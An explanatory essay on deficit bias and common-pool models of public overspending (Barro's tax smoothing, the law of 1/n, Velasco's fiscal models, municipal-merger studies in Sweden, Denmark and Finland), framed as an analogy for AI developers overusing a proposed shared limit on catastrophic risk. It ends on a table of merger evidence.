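# Deficit bias and the common-pool problem as a model for overspending a shared AI risk allowance

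## Public debt, deficit bias and the idea of a risk allowance

Deficit bias is the tendency of governments to borrow more than would serve the public over time, beyond what recessions, wars or investment justify. Economists mostly trace it to incentives, because the people who decide to borrow benefit now while much of the cost falls on others. People who work on AI safety have proposed a shared risk allowance, a single limit on the total probability of catastrophe that all AI developers together may cause over some period. Developers, and the governments that oversee them, might have the same reasons to overdraw this allowance that governments have to overborrow.

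Public debt is the easier half of the comparison because economists have long records of it and a fairly precise idea of how much borrowing would be right.

### Deficits, debt and tax smoothing

A government runs a deficit in any year when it pays out more than it collects, and it covers the gap by selling bonds. Its debt is the stock of bonds still outstanding, so roughly the sum of past deficits less past surpluses. Barro (1979), in *On the Determination of the Public Debt*, wrote the yearly budget as

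$$G_t + r\,b_{t-1} = T_t + (b_t - b_{t-1})$$

where *G* is spending on everything except interest, *r* the interest rate, *T* tax revenue and *b* the debt at the end of the year. The last term, the change in debt, is the deficit. Leave out the interest payments and what remains, *G* minus *T*, is the primary deficit. Economists usually divide debt by GDP, the value of a year's output, since a large economy can carry more of it. That ratio can fall even while the government runs deficits, as long as the economy grows faster than the debt.

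The equation does not determine whether a deficit is too large. In *The Political Economy of Government Debt*, Alesina and Passalacqua (2016) ask why governments accumulate more debt than optimal fiscal policy would imply, so "bias" has meaning only relative to a definition of optimal policy. Most economists start from Barro's account of optimal policy.

Barro accepted, as a first approximation, that it makes no difference whether a government taxes or borrows, because people who receive a tax cut funded by bonds foresee the later tax bill and save to meet it. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence. He conceded that those who believed it had "an embarrassing absence of a theory of public debt creation". To supply one, he added the realistic assumption that taxes waste resources, through the expense of collecting them and through the work and trade they discourage, and that this waste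 grows faster than the tax rate. Suppose it grows with the square of the rate. Taxing the same income at 20 percent one year and 30 percent the next produces 400 + 900 = 1,300 units of waste. Taxing it at 25 percent in both years raises the same money and wastes 1,250. Applied to every future year, this reasoning implies that the best plan is a constant tax rate, with debt rising or falling to cover yearly differences between spending and revenue, a policy known as tax smoothing.

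Barro (1986), in *The Behavior of United States Deficits*, gave a plainer version. Write *g* and *y* for actual spending and income, *g\** and *y\** for their normal levels, and *n* for the economy's growth rate. The smoothed tax rate is [*g\** + (*r* − *n*)*b*] / *y\**, and the debt then changes by

$$\frac{db}{dt} = \left(1 - \frac{y}{y^*}\right)\left[g^* + (r-n)b\right] + (g - g^*) + nb$$

The three terms are revenue lost in a recession, temporarily high spending, and ordinary growth of the debt in line with the economy.

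Suppose an economy has a normal output of 100 that grows 2 percent a year, normal government spending of 20, debt of 50 and an interest rate of 3 percent. The smoothed tax rate is 20.5 percent. In an ordinary year the government spends 21.5 including interest, collects 20.5 and borrows 1. Debt and output both grow 2 percent, so debt stays at half of output. If a recession pushes output 5 percent below normal, the deficit roughly doubles to 2 with no change in the tax rate. If a surprise war cost 10 and lasted a year, paying for it from that year's taxes would require a tax rate above 30 percent. Under smoothing, the government borrows nearly all of the cost and permanently raises the tax rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

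The reason the ratio falls afterwards is less obvious. Barro's theory contains no target for debt, so a government that had treated the war as a complete surprise would carry the higher ratio from then on. But a government that expects an occasional war includes it in normal spending. Its actual spending in a peaceful year is then below normal, and the ratio drifts down until the next war. The older record matches this pattern. The US federal government paid off its debt entirely in 1835, and Barro points to a marked tendency for the ratio to fall in peacetime years without recessions.

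The same applies to foreseen costs. If a government knows that pension spending will rise in five years, smoothing requires it to raise taxes now and run a surplus until then. Barro made this point in a footnote in 1979, and it matters a great deal for judging the last fifty years of public debt.

When he tested the theory on US debt since the First World War, the data broadly agreed with it, although debt rose more in recessions than constant tax rates could explain. He suspected that governments were also trying to steady the economy, which is a second good reason to borrow, since extra public spending in a slump can raise output and employment. *The Motives to Borrow* (Fatás, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) adds another reason, which is to fund large investments such as infrastructure that cost a lot at once but may raise growth and tax revenue for decades. Borrowing lets the people who will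 use a bridge help pay for it. Government bonds also give savers a safe place to put their money.

### Half a century of rising debt

If governments borrowed only for these reasons, debt would rise in bad times and fall in good ones. Yared (2019), in *Rising Government Debt*, examined 22 advanced economies and found a long-term rise instead. US debt reached a low point relative to GDP in the mid-1970s and has since trended upward, towards levels last seen around the Second World War. Debt in the other advanced economies, taken together, followed a similar course.

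Shocks such as the financial crisis explain part of the rise in public debt. Gross debt of the US central government went from 64 percent of GDP in 2007 to 90 percent in 2010. But Fatás and colleagues find that the average ratio in the G7 countries had roughly doubled before the crisis, in mostly tranquil years, from about 40 percent in the 1970s to over 80 percent by 2007. Public investment doesn't explain the rise. In their simple regression for advanced economies, a rise of one point in the debt ratio goes with only 0.04 points more public investment. They warn that this is a correlation, and that other researchers find that its sign differs between countries with low and high debt.

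Yared's strongest evidence concerns ageing. In the countries he studies, the share of people aged 65 and over rose from 9.3 percent in 1960 to 18.5 percent in 2015. In the United States, Social Security (the federal pension scheme) grew from 2.6 percent of GDP in 1968 to 4.9 percent in 2017, and Medicare, which covers health care for older people, grew from 0.6 to 3.7 percent. These increases were no surprise, since official US forecasts had on average predicted larger ones. Smoothing therefore called for governments to pay down debt in advance, and by more where the population was ageing faster. Instead, between 1980 and 2015, each extra percentage point in the elderly share went with almost 12 points more debt, with a standard error of 2.4.

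That is a line fitted to 22 points, and it can't show that ageing caused the borrowing. A defender might also say that by 2015 Japan, the extreme case, had reached the expensive years, when smoothing allows a country to run down its savings. But Japan would have needed savings first, and it owes about twice its GDP.

Yared considers two further defences of rising public debt. The first is that governments should issue more safe bonds when private borrowers find credit hard to get or when demand for safe assets rises. But credit became easier to get from 1980 to 2007, and US household debt rose from 62 to 123 percent of income. Foreign demand for safe assets did surge, but only from the late 1990s, about twenty years after public debt began to climb. The theory also implies that small countries should have responded most, whereas larger economies added more debt. The second defence is that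 public debt can usefully absorb excess saving in a country that has accumulated too much capital. Yared cites a 1989 study that found no sign of such excess capital in rich countries, but notes that newer work with different data makes the finding less secure.

He concludes that politics must be behind the trend by ruling out other explanations, so his conclusion is only as strong as the list of explanations he considered. He also admits that nobody has shown that the political theories can account for the size of the rise. Still, borrowing through calm years ahead of costs that everyone could foresee is very hard to reconcile with Barro's theory.

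The newest full tables come from the IMF, the International Monetary Fund, in its *Fiscal Monitor* of April 2026. They count gross debt at all levels of government, as a percentage of GDP:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 | 2031 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 82.1 | 97.4 | 93.9 | 102.3 |
| Advanced economies | 100.9 | 119.3 | 108.0 | 114.8 |
| Advanced economies without the US | 95.5 | 110.0 | 95.3 | 93.4 |
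| United States | 108.8 | 132.6 | 123.9 | 142.1 |
| Germany | 58.7 | 68.0 | 62.9 | 73.7 |
| Japan | 206.3 | 228.8 | 206.5 | 192.8 |
| China | 59.8 | 70.1 | 99.2 | 126.8 |

The pandemic is a fair test of the tax-smoothing benchmark because there is wide agreement that governments should have borrowed in 2020. Public debt in rich countries outside the United States, taken as a group, has since returned to its 2019 share of GDP, much as tax smoothing implies, though that share was already high after a long rise. The United States and China have not followed this pattern. The IMF expects the US deficit to stay near 7.5 percent of GDP every year to 2031, while world output grows steadily at around 3 percent. Weighted averages also hide differences between countries. According to the IMF's *Debt is higher and rising faster in 80 percent of global economy* (2025), more than two-thirds of 175 economies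 owed more than before the pandemic.

### The case that high debt is not a bias

Barro's 1986 paper attributed the federal deficits of the early 1980s, which many Americans thought were abnormal, mostly to the usual response to recession and expected inflation. It fitted his equation to data from 1920 to 1982 and concluded that the process that produced deficits had not changed. Because the data end early in the long rise in debt, the paper does not show whether the deficits of the following decades were normal too.

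Low interest rates are a better defence of rising debt. Barro assumed that the interest rate exceeds the growth rate. If growth is higher, the term (*r* − *n*)*b* turns negative, and the debt shrinks relative to the economy without anyone repaying it. A country that owes one year's GDP, pays 3 percent interest and grows 5 percent a year (both including inflation) can run a primary deficit of almost 2 percent of GDP forever without raising its debt ratio. Low rates also mean that a government trying to smooth taxes should borrow more after a given shock. Taxes have to rise at once to cover the future interest, as Fatás and colleagues explain, so when rates are low the tax rise is smaller and the borrowing larger. On this view, some of the increase in debt since the 1990s was a sensible response to lower interest rates.

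This argument cannot excuse the first two decades of the rise in debt, which came before the inflow of foreign savings that Yared associates with falling rates. Rates have also risen recently. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), in *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, report that the average yield on ten-year G7 government bonds rose by more than a percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest in nearly two decades. They put the world's primary deficit at 3.3 percent of GDP in 2026, against the roughly 2.6 percent that would hold the debt ratio steady. The 2.6 percent figure implies that growth still exceeds the average interest rate by a little under three percentage points. The defenders' arithmetic therefore still holds for the world as a whole, but governments are borrowing more than it allows for a stable ratio. In the fuller text that Eurasia Review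 reprinted, Dabla-Norris and Valdes add that in a growing number of countries the rate on new debt already exceeds expected growth.

A government might rationally choose a higher debt ratio, and a stable one has no special standing in Barro's theory. But the interest rate depends partly on that choice. Dabla-Norris and Valdes cite evidence that long-term US rates have become more sensitive to projected debt, so a country that borrows heavily because rates are low may help to raise them. Valdes, who heads the IMF's fiscal department, complained in the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026) that "a proper reaction is largely absent in many countries". The IMF's job is to press for such reactions. Even without sharing its urgency, one can accept that crises and cheap credit justify a good part of today's debt, but not the failure to save for foreseeable pensions.

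### From borrowing to risk

Economists have many explanations for deficit bias. Alesina and Perotti (1995), in *The Political Economy of Budget Deficits*, sorted them into six groups, one of which is that naive voters don't see the future tax bill. Three explanations bear on AI risk. In a common-pool problem, each group gets the full benefit of the spending it asks for but bears only part of the cost, so all of them ask for too much. Politicians who may soon lose office care most about what they can spend before then, and some may borrow deliberately so that a successor has less to spend (strategic debt). Governments are also time-inconsistent, meaning that they sincerely plan to be thrifty later but no longer want to be when the time comes.

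A shared risk allowance, often called a risk budget, would put AI developers in a position similar to the borrowers'. Suppose governments agreed on the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept from all AI development over, say, a decade. Each developer would use up some of that allowance by training and releasing dangerous systems, leaving less for the others. No such shared limit appears to be in force anywhere, so the comparison is between a well-documented habit of governments and an arrangement that has only been proposed. As with debt, judging overuse requires a benchmark. AI may bring benefits that are worth some danger, much as a war or a bridge may be worth some debt. If governments set the limit far too low, a developer who exceeded it might be taking no more risk than a sensible public would have allowed.

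## How sharing the bill leads to overspending

In the common-pool explanation of deficits, the pool is tax revenue. The classic case is a local project, such as a town's harbour, that the whole country pays for. *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) set out the version of the idea that economists and political scientists still debate.

### Five districts and one tax bill

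Chen and Malhotra (2007), in *The Law of k/n*, restate the model. A legislature has *n* members, one for each district, and each member alone decides the size of the project in their own district. The other members let it through, a norm that political scientists call universalism. All districts then split the total cost. If a project that costs *x* brings its district benefits of *b(x)*, and tax shares are equal, district *i* ends up with

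$$b(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\left(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n\right)$$

The district enlarges its project until the benefit of one more unit of spending falls to the district's share of the cost, which is 1/*n*, so it stops where *b′(x)* = 1/*n*. One more unit costs the whole country 1, so the efficient project is smaller, with *b′(x)* = 1. The gap between the two projects widens as *n* grows, which is why the result is called the law of 1/*n*. Some models of competing AI developers contain a similar fraction, with danger in place of taxes.

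Suppose a project that costs *x* is worth 10 ln *x* to its district, or nothing if *x* is less than 1. The marginal benefit is 10/*x*, so the efficient project costs 10, and if every district builds at that size, each gains 10 ln 10 − 10, or about 13. If five districts split the total bill equally, each pays only one-fifth of the cost of its own project, so it sets 10/*x* equal to one-fifth and builds a project costing 50. Each district then pays 50, its share of the 250 total, for a project worth about 39 to it, which leaves it about 11 worse off than if no district had built anything.

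A district that holds back alone makes itself worse off. If the other four build at 50 and the fifth builds at 10, the fifth loses 19 instead of 11. If all five promise to build at 10 and one builds at 50 anyway, that district gains 21 instead of 13, while the others gain only 5 each. So every district overbuilds whatever it expects the others to do, even if it understands the whole calculation. With the same benefit function, each district would still gain 10 if two shared the bill and 4 if three did. With four or more, the projects become a net loss.

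### From large budgets to debt

That calculation doesn't include debt. The five districts could overbuild and raise enough taxes to pay for it in the same year, which would make the budget too large but leave it balanced. *A Model of Endogenous Fiscal Deficits and Delayed Fiscal Reforms* (Velasco, 1999) makes this criticism of earlier common-pool models. To explain deficits, the pool has to include money the government hasn't collected yet.

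The simplest case has two years. The government has wealth *W* to spend over both, there is no interest, and *n* groups each take what they like in the first year. They split the remainder equally in the second. If a group's satisfaction in each year is the logarithm of what it receives, group *i* chooses its first-year take *g* to maximise

$$\ln g_i + \ln\left(\frac{W - g_1 - \dots - g_n}{n}\right)$$

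The best choice satisfies

$$\frac{1}{g_i} = \frac{1}{W - g_1 - \dots - g_n}$$

which means that each group takes exactly as much as all of them together leave behind. Since the groups are alike, each takes *W*/(*n* + 1) and first-year spending is *nW*/(*n* + 1). A single planner who cared equally about everybody would spend *W*/2.

With *W* = 100 and three groups, first-year spending is 75. Each group gets 25 in the first year and 8.3 in the second, whereas the planner would give it 16.7 in both. The groups receive the full 100 either way, so the loss comes entirely from the timing. Each group would be just as happy with 14.4 in both years, about 13 percent less than the planner would give it.

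Now suppose the 100 arrives as tax revenue of 50 a year. The planner spends 50 each year and never borrows. The three groups spend 75 in the first year, so the government borrows 25 and has to repay it out of the second year's 50. In general, the government borrows a fraction (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of a year's revenue. This fraction is 0 for one group and 1/2 for three, and it approaches 1 as the number of groups grows.

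The groups in this example overspend even though they value both years equally and know that the debt must be repaid. A group that leaves one unit in the pool gets back only a third of it, because the other two will claim the rest. Balancing the budget amounts to saving in the shared pool, which no group wants to do when the others can spend what it saves.

Velasco extended the argument to a government that lasts forever. He measures the pool as everything the government could still raise, now and in the future, after paying its debts. If *R* is one plus the interest rate and *w* is the size of the pool, then

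$$\frac{w_{t+1}}{w_t} = \frac{R}{1 + n(R-1)}$$

With one group the ratio is 1 and the pool stays constant. At an interest rate of 3 percent, two groups shrink it by nearly 3 percent a year. Five groups shrink it by more than 10 percent a year and use up half of it in a little over six years. The government earns 3 percent a year on a unit left in the pool, but to any one of the five groups that unit seems to lose almost 8 percent a year, because the other four keep taking some. Over time the groups' transfers shrink and then turn into taxes, which gradually rise towards the most the groups can pay.

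No rich country has come near that speed. Groups in Velasco's model take what they want, subject only to a rule that keeps the government solvent, while real finance ministries resist more. The direction the model predicts is therefore more believable than the size, and Velasco points to places where resistance was weak. In Argentina and Brazil, provinces and states ran deficits that the federal government eventually covered. They borrowed from state development banks that the central bank refinanced, asked for special grants around election time, or left suppliers unpaid until the federal authorities settled the bills. State firms in Eastern Europe could count on similar rescues, and by one estimate Velasco cites, subsidies to them averaged almost 10 percent of GDP in the 1980s.

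Velasco's *Debts and Deficits with Fragmented Fiscal Policymaking* shows that the same reasoning can lead to several paths from the same starting debt, so the number of groups alone doesn't determine how much a country will borrow.

### Windfalls and wars of attrition

The economists Aaron Tornell and Philip Lane found that a richer pool can make overspending worse, and named this the voracity effect. In their account, groups can move what they take from the pool to somewhere safe, such as a foreign bank account, where it earns less but no rival can reach it.

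Suppose money in the pool earns a return α, money moved to a safe place outside it earns β, and each of *n* groups takes a fraction *x* of the pool every year. Money that one group leaves in the pool earns α, less what the other *n* − 1 groups take, so its return to that group is α − (*n* − 1)*x*. If this return were higher than β, groups would leave more in the pool, and if it were lower, they would take everything out. Withdrawals therefore settle where the two returns are equal, at *x* = (α − β)/(*n* − 1). With three groups, a pool that earns 6 percent and a safe return of 4 percent, each group takes 1 percent a year and the pool grows by 3 percent. If an export boom raises the pool's return to 8 percent, each group takes 2 percent and the pool's growth falls to 2 percent.

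Having more groups does less harm in this model, whereas in Velasco's model it always drains the pool faster. With five groups and the same boom, each takes 1 percent and the pool grows by 3 percent. The models differ because groups here can move money to the safe place, and its return limits how unattractive the pool can become before everyone leaves. Whether extra groups make matters worse therefore depends on what else they can do with the money.

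A separate puzzle is why governments let debt grow for years when everyone can see that it has to stop. If taxes must rise eventually, waiting only adds interest, and often inflation. In 1991, Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen explained the delay as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first.

In a simple example, two groups must eventually accept new taxes worth 12 in total. The group that gives in first will pay 8 and the other will pay 4, so outlasting the rival is worth 4. Each month of delay costs each group 0.2 through inflation and disruption. A group will wait another month whenever it thinks its rival has more than a 5 percent chance of giving in during that month, since 5 percent of 4 is 0.2. Neither group knows how much the delay hurts the other. If they did, the group that suffered more would know it was going to lose and would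 give in at once. After ten months of delay, the groups have lost 4 between them, a third of the tax bill. If the taxes were split equally no matter who gave in first, neither group would gain by waiting.

Velasco gives a different reason for delay. He supposes that overspending also brings a fixed yearly waste, such as the cost of lobbying, which ends only if all groups agree to balance the budget. They can enforce this pact by threatening to return to overspending permanently if anyone cheats. When debt is low, the pool is large and a group gains a lot by cheating. As debt grows, the pool shrinks but the yearly waste stays the same, so ending the waste matters more, and at some level of debt the pact starts to hold. This would justify the popular belief that "things have to get very bad before they can get better again". A fall in government revenue therefore makes reform happen sooner,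 and Velasco shows that it could leave the groups better off than if revenue had not fallen.

His equations also allow the pact to hold at every level of debt. Some algebra shows that this happens as long as the interest rate over one period, the time the other groups need to notice cheating and retaliate, is below 100 percent. At 3 percent a year, money takes more than 23 years to double, and no cabinet needs that long to spot an overspending ministry. So with ordinary interest rates, Velasco's groups could have balanced the budget all along. If they didn't, they probably never agreed on a pact or didn't believe the threat behind it. Overspending remains an equilibrium in that case, since no group gains by holding back alone. The debt threshold is therefore a weak explanation of delay, and the war of attrition, which requires only an unequal split and some ignorance, is a better one.

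### Taxes, ceilings and finance ministers

If the problem is that each group ignores most of the cost, the remedy is to make someone consider all of it. *A Common Pool Theory of Deficit Bias Correction* (Krogstrup and Wyplosz, 2006) compares several ways of doing this. It adds a second country to Velasco's two-period model because European governments worried that one member's deficit would harm the others by raising interest rates or forcing a rescue.

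Each country has *n* groups, which can pay at most *G* in taxes between them each year. A finance minister can also borrow an amount *X* to invest, which raises next year's revenue by *f(X)*. A fraction λ of each country's debt falls on the other country. Overborrowing now has two sources, a domestic pool that the groups share and an international one that the countries share. Left to themselves, the groups and ministers run a deficit of

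$$B = \frac{n-(1-\lambda)}{n+(1-\lambda)}\,G + \frac{n}{n+(1-\lambda)}\,[f(X)-X] + X$$

The first term comes from groups competing for transfers. When λ is zero, it becomes the fraction (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) from the two-year example. The second term is the groups' claim on the profit from investment, and the third is the investment itself. Even with powerful interest groups, the best deficit is *X* plus half of the profit, so their influence doesn't justify a rule that forbids all deficits.

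The minister invests until *f′(X)* = 1 − λ, because the other country will pay part of the bill. That is too much, since the best level is where *f′(X)* = 1. The number of groups at home does not affect the minister's choice of *X*.

The figures below compare the remedies for three groups, with *G* = 100, λ = 0.2 and an investment that returns 2√(10*X*). They follow from Krogstrup and Wyplosz's formulas, but the inputs are only illustrative. The welfare column converts each group's two years into an equally good steady income, measured from the heaviest tax the group can bear, and sets the best outcome at 100.

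| Arrangement | Investment | First-year transfers | Deficit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| No restraint | 15.6 | 65.3 | 80.9 | 81 |
| Movable ceiling, weak minister | 10 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 87 |
| Firm ceiling, weak minister | 1.3 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 98 |
| National planner, no ceiling | 15.6 | 16.3 | 31.9 | 99 |
| Limit on transfers only | 15.6 | 4.7 | 20.3 | 99.7 |
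| Ceiling with a strong minister | 10 | 5 | 15 | 100 |

A minister is strong in this sense if they can settle the investment budget before the groups make their claims. The groups then get whatever is left under the ceiling, and a ceiling of 15 gives the best outcome. If the groups move first, investment gets whatever they leave. The authority can still limit transfers, but only by setting the ceiling so low that investment falls from 10 to 1.3. The loss is small in this example because the investment isn't very profitable, but it would be much larger if borrowing paid for something vital.

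The movable ceiling does badly because the groups take their transfers first, knowing that the authority will then raise the ceiling to save the investment. With a strong minister, however, even a movable ceiling gives the best result, because nothing is left to bargain over by the time the groups get their turn.

A national planner, meaning an independent fiscal council or a minister who controls the entire budget, ends domestic competition over the shared budget but still hopes to pass some debt to other countries. A golden rule, which limits transfers but not investment, has the same weakness. It also requires someone to decide what counts as investment, and Krogstrup and Wyplosz expect governments to respond with creative accounting.

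The order of the middle rows can change. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the national planner scores slightly worse than the firm ceiling with a weak minister, because more of the problem now lies between the countries. Krogstrup and Wyplosz also conclude, more generally, that the ranking depends on whether the domestic or the international common-pool problem is worse. They think the domestic one matters more, and that there is no agreement on how large the international one is or how it works.

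Economists usually try a corrective tax before any of these measures, charging each user for the cost it puts on others. Krogstrup and Wyplosz calculate that two would be needed here, a tax of λ/(1 − λ) on all debt, which is 25 percent in the example, and a tax of *n* − 1 on transfers, which is 200 percent with three groups. An international body would have to collect both from sovereign governments and pay the money back as a fixed sum that no group could influence. Krogstrup and Wyplosz regard this as impractical, which seems right.

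Their ceiling also depends on the two countries being identical, so that one limit binds both. If a loose limit binds only one of them, the other can still pass on its debts. Setting a separate limit for each doesn't solve this, because the country with the larger deficit still gains. A later version, *A common pool theory of supranational deficit ceilings* (Wyplosz and Krogstrup, 2010), finds that a supranational limit does better than similar national limits. It still doesn't remove the bias unless each country also has a domestic institution that can commit to productive spending in advance.

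Jürgen von Hagen and Ian Harden studied budget procedures in the European Community in the early 1990s. They treated the budget as a contest between spending ministers, each of whom wants more for their own department, and found two workable ways to restrain spending. A government can give the finance minister power over the other ministers, or the ministers can negotiate binding spending targets at the start. Velasco reports that in the 1980s the three countries with the weakest budget procedures ran average deficits of 11 percent of GDP, while the three with the strongest averaged 2 percent. These figures can't show that the procedures caused the lower deficits, since a country that dislikes debt may also choose strict procedures.

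Krogstrup and Wyplosz note, citing the same research, that which method suits a government depends on who is in it. Ministers from a single party win or lose the next election together, so they can let one of them reject spending. Coalition partners have reason to distrust a finance minister from a rival party, who might cut their projects and spare his own, so targets suit them better. But targets still leave each minister tempted to overspend, like the district that promised to build at 10, so somebody has to monitor the totals through the year.

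A finance minister with only partial power can still help a great deal, because the worst of the damage comes from groups that ignore nearly all of the cost of their projects. In the five-district example, each district counts only a fifth of the cost of its project. If the minister makes each district count half of the cost it ignores, the share it counts rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its project shrinks from 50 to 16.7, and its result improves from a loss of 11 to a gain of 11.5. The best possible gain is 13.

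All of this assumes that the finance minister wants to restrain spending. Krogstrup and Wyplosz point out that if deficits arise because the government itself prefers to spend now and save later, giving the minister more power changes nothing, because the minister faces the same elections as the rest of the government.

### When more groups spend less

The law of 1/*n* assumes that the legislature approves every project districts request. In a real legislature projects are put to a vote, and a bare majority has no reason to pay for everybody. Suppose three of the five districts form a coalition and fund only their own projects. Together they pay three-fifths of the bill, so they set 10/*x* equal to 0.6 and spend 16.7 on each project. The total is 50, the same as for five efficient projects, but it goes to three oversized projects and two districts get none. Each coalition member gains 18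 and each outsider loses 10. The country's net gain is 34, compared with 65 at best and −54 when the legislature approves every request.

A majority always pays at least half of the bill, so with these benefits its projects never reach twice the efficient size, even in a legislature of five hundred. This holds only if the coalition plans its spending as one body. If its members choose their projects separately, each again considers only its own small share of the cost.

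Political parties can hold a coalition together, and they can restrain spending even without any power inside the legislature, though not dependably. Primo and Snyder, in *Party Strength, the Personal Vote, and Government Spending*, argue that where voters choose by party, a legislator gains less from winning a personal following with local projects. They estimate that US states with strong party organisations spend at least 4 percent less. Grossman (2005) analyses parties whose legislators, once elected, want something different from what the party promised in the campaign, and finds that as party discipline gets stricter, local spending can rise over some range and fall over another.

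Adding districts may also reduce spending. Snyder and Primo (2008), in *Public Goods and the Law of 1/n*, questioned the original model's assumptions about benefits and costs. According to Chen and Malhotra's summary of an earlier version of the argument, the law holds for projects that only one district can enjoy. It may disappear if districts pay part of the cost themselves, if benefits spill over to neighbours, or if one resident's use of a project leaves no less for others in the district.

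An invented case shows how adding districts can first raise spending and then lower it. A state has a fixed population, and a park costing *x* would be worth 20√*x* if everyone in the state could use it. Divide the people equally among *n* districts, each with a park that only its own residents use. Each district pays a fifth of the cost of its own park, and the whole state shares the rest. With one district, the state spends 100 on parks. With four it spends 156, as the common-pool argument predicts. With twenty it spends only 87, because each district is so small that paying a fifth of the cost deters it from building much.

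Twenty tiny districts spend less in total than four larger ones, but they overspend by a larger factor. The twenty ought to spend only 5 in total and overspend by a factor of seventeen, while the four ought to spend 25 and overspend by a factor of six. Judging the common-pool problem by total spending alone would therefore give the false impression that dividing the state further had solved it.

Chen and Malhotra found another reversal in legislatures with two chambers. Their model drops universalism and requires a majority in both houses. It also assumes that a project benefits a whole upper-house district, which in most US states contains several lower-house districts. A senator still gets the full benefit of a local project, but a representative shares it with the other representatives in the same senate district. The more of them there are, the less each gains from the effort of proposing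 a project. Spending therefore rises with the number of senators and falls with the number of representatives per senator. Chen and Malhotra based the assumption about projects partly on interviews with the offices of 26 representatives in Missouri and Iowa, who mostly worked with their own senator and seldom with representatives from other senate districts.

They admit that the result depends on the type of project. If everyone in the district could enjoy the whole project, as with clean air, and legislators cared about the average voter, more representatives would raise spending too. Even without a second chamber, the size of a legislature may have mixed effects on spending. Crowley (2019), in *The Law of 1/n Revisited*, argues that larger legislatures also find it harder to act together, so spending doesn't rise in a straight line with the number of seats.

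## What municipal mergers, council sizes and laboratory games show

Theory alone can't settle whether adding groups increases spending. A good test needs a shared pool that appears for reasons unrelated to anyone's finances. Governments in Sweden, Denmark and Finland created hundreds of such pools when they merged small municipalities into larger ones.

Between the announcement of a merger and the day it takes effect, each council still borrows and spends alone. Afterwards, the whole population of the new municipality repays all the old debts. Each municipality keeps its own residents until the merger, which avoids the reversal that Primo and Snyder described for a fixed population split into ever smaller districts.

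The two-year example of groups sharing a treasury adapts easily to this case. Suppose a municipality collects *y* per resident each year, will merge after the first year, and will then supply a share *s* of the new population. If it borrows *d* per resident, each of its residents later repays only *sd*. A council that values both years equally, and expects its partners to borrow nothing, chooses *d* to maximise

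$$\ln(y+d)+\ln(y-sd)$$

and the best choice is

$$d=\frac{1-s}{2s}\,y$$

If its partners don't borrow, a municipality that will make up half of the new one would borrow half a year's revenue, and one that will make up a tenth would borrow four and a half years' revenue. The sums fall if the partners borrow too, but four equal partners would still borrow 60 percent of a year's revenue each. So merging municipalities should borrow more than others, and the smallest partners should borrow the most.

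### Borrowing before a merger

In 1946 the Swedish parliament approved a detailed plan for compulsory mergers of rural municipalities. The mergers took effect in 1952 and cut the number of rural municipalities from 2,284 to 823. *Merged Municipalities, Higher Debt* (Jordahl and Liang, 2006) compared 1,980 municipalities that merged with 300 that didn't. By law, each new municipality inherited the debts of the municipalities it replaced, and no rule required balanced budgets.

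Jordahl and Liang found that between 1947 and 1951, merging municipalities borrowed 28.7 kronor more per resident than comparable ones that did not merge, with a standard error of 8.4. The difference was about 14 percent of a year's revenue. This estimate allows for the local district and for differences in size and revenue per resident. Without those adjustments, debt rose less in the merging municipalities, by about 28 kronor per resident compared with 38 in the others. The others were larger and collected more revenue per resident, and both traits went with faster borrowing. On average, slightly fewer than four municipalities went into each new one, so the two-year model predicts the right direction but overstates the size of the effect by a factor of about four.

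An estimate that changes sign after adjustment deserves some suspicion. When Jordahl and Liang instead matched each merging municipality with similar ones that stayed independent, their estimates ranged from 13 to 36 kronor, and none was significant at the 5 percent level. Their draft had attributed all of the merging municipalities' new debt to the coming mergers, but the published version of 2010 attributed 52 percent of it, or 1.5 percent of revenues. The effect probably exists, but its size is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

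Denmark cut the number of its municipalities from 271 to 98 on 1 January 2007. Houlberg (2014), *David og Goliat i kassen før lukketid* (roughly, "David and Goliath at the till before closing time"), compared 234 municipalities that merged with 29 that did not. Between 2001 and the end of 2006, the merging municipalities ran down their cash by 1,759 kroner more per resident than the others (standard error 517) and added 3,272 kroner more per resident in long-term debt (standard error 806). Together these come to about 9 percent of annual Danish local government spending per resident, judging by the 2007 national total in Hansen (2012), *Loven om 1 over n og kommunesammenlægningerne i 2007*.

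Houlberg's cash figure is more reliable than his debt figure. Before 2004, the year councils learned that mergers were coming, debt was already rising in the municipalities that would merge and falling in the others. This difference is not significant once he controls for wealth and spending needs, but he still expects the cash estimates to be more valid. However, by 2003 the merging municipalities had already drawn down about 700 kroner more cash per resident than the others. Houlberg suggests that councils may have anticipated the reform, since a government commission was then working on it. The two groups may also have been diverging for some unrelated reason.

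Some of the missing cash went on the merger itself, including committees, consultants and new computer systems. The committees cost about 160 kroner per resident in 2006, but nobody knows exactly what the rest cost. These costs can't explain the extra debt, because Danish municipalities may borrow only for construction.

Blom-Hansen (2010), in *Municipal Amalgamations and Common Pool Problems*, also found that Danish councillors used their municipalities' last years of independence to pay for local projects. *Common pool problems in voluntary municipal mergers* (Saarimaa and Tukiainen, 2015) found similar behaviour in Finland, where municipalities took on debt and spent their cash reserves, putting the money mostly into investment and running costs. In their 2013 working paper, Saarimaa and Tukiainen called this somewhat surprising because the Finnish mergers were voluntary. One might expect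 councils that choose their partners to insist on financial restraint before merging.

### Whether smaller partners borrowed more

The evidence that a shared pool encourages borrowing is fairly consistent across the three countries, but the evidence on the size of the pool is less consistent. *Do merging local governments free ride on their counterparts when facing boundary reform?* (Tyrefors, 2009) examines a later round of Swedish mergers, mostly completed between 1969 and 1974. *Common pool size and project size* (Hansen, 2014) examines the running costs of Danish municipalities from 1996 to 2006.

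| Mergers | Source | Measure of the incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1952 | Jordahl and Liang | Partners' population relative to own | No clear effect on debt |
| Sweden, 1969–74 | Tyrefors | Own share of new population | Smaller partners added more debt |
| Denmark, 2007 | Blom-Hansen | Own share of new population | No effect on last-minute spending |
| Denmark, 2007 | Houlberg | Own share of new population | Smaller partners added more debt and used more cash |
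| Denmark, 2007 | Hansen | Number of partners | More partners, higher running costs in the last year |
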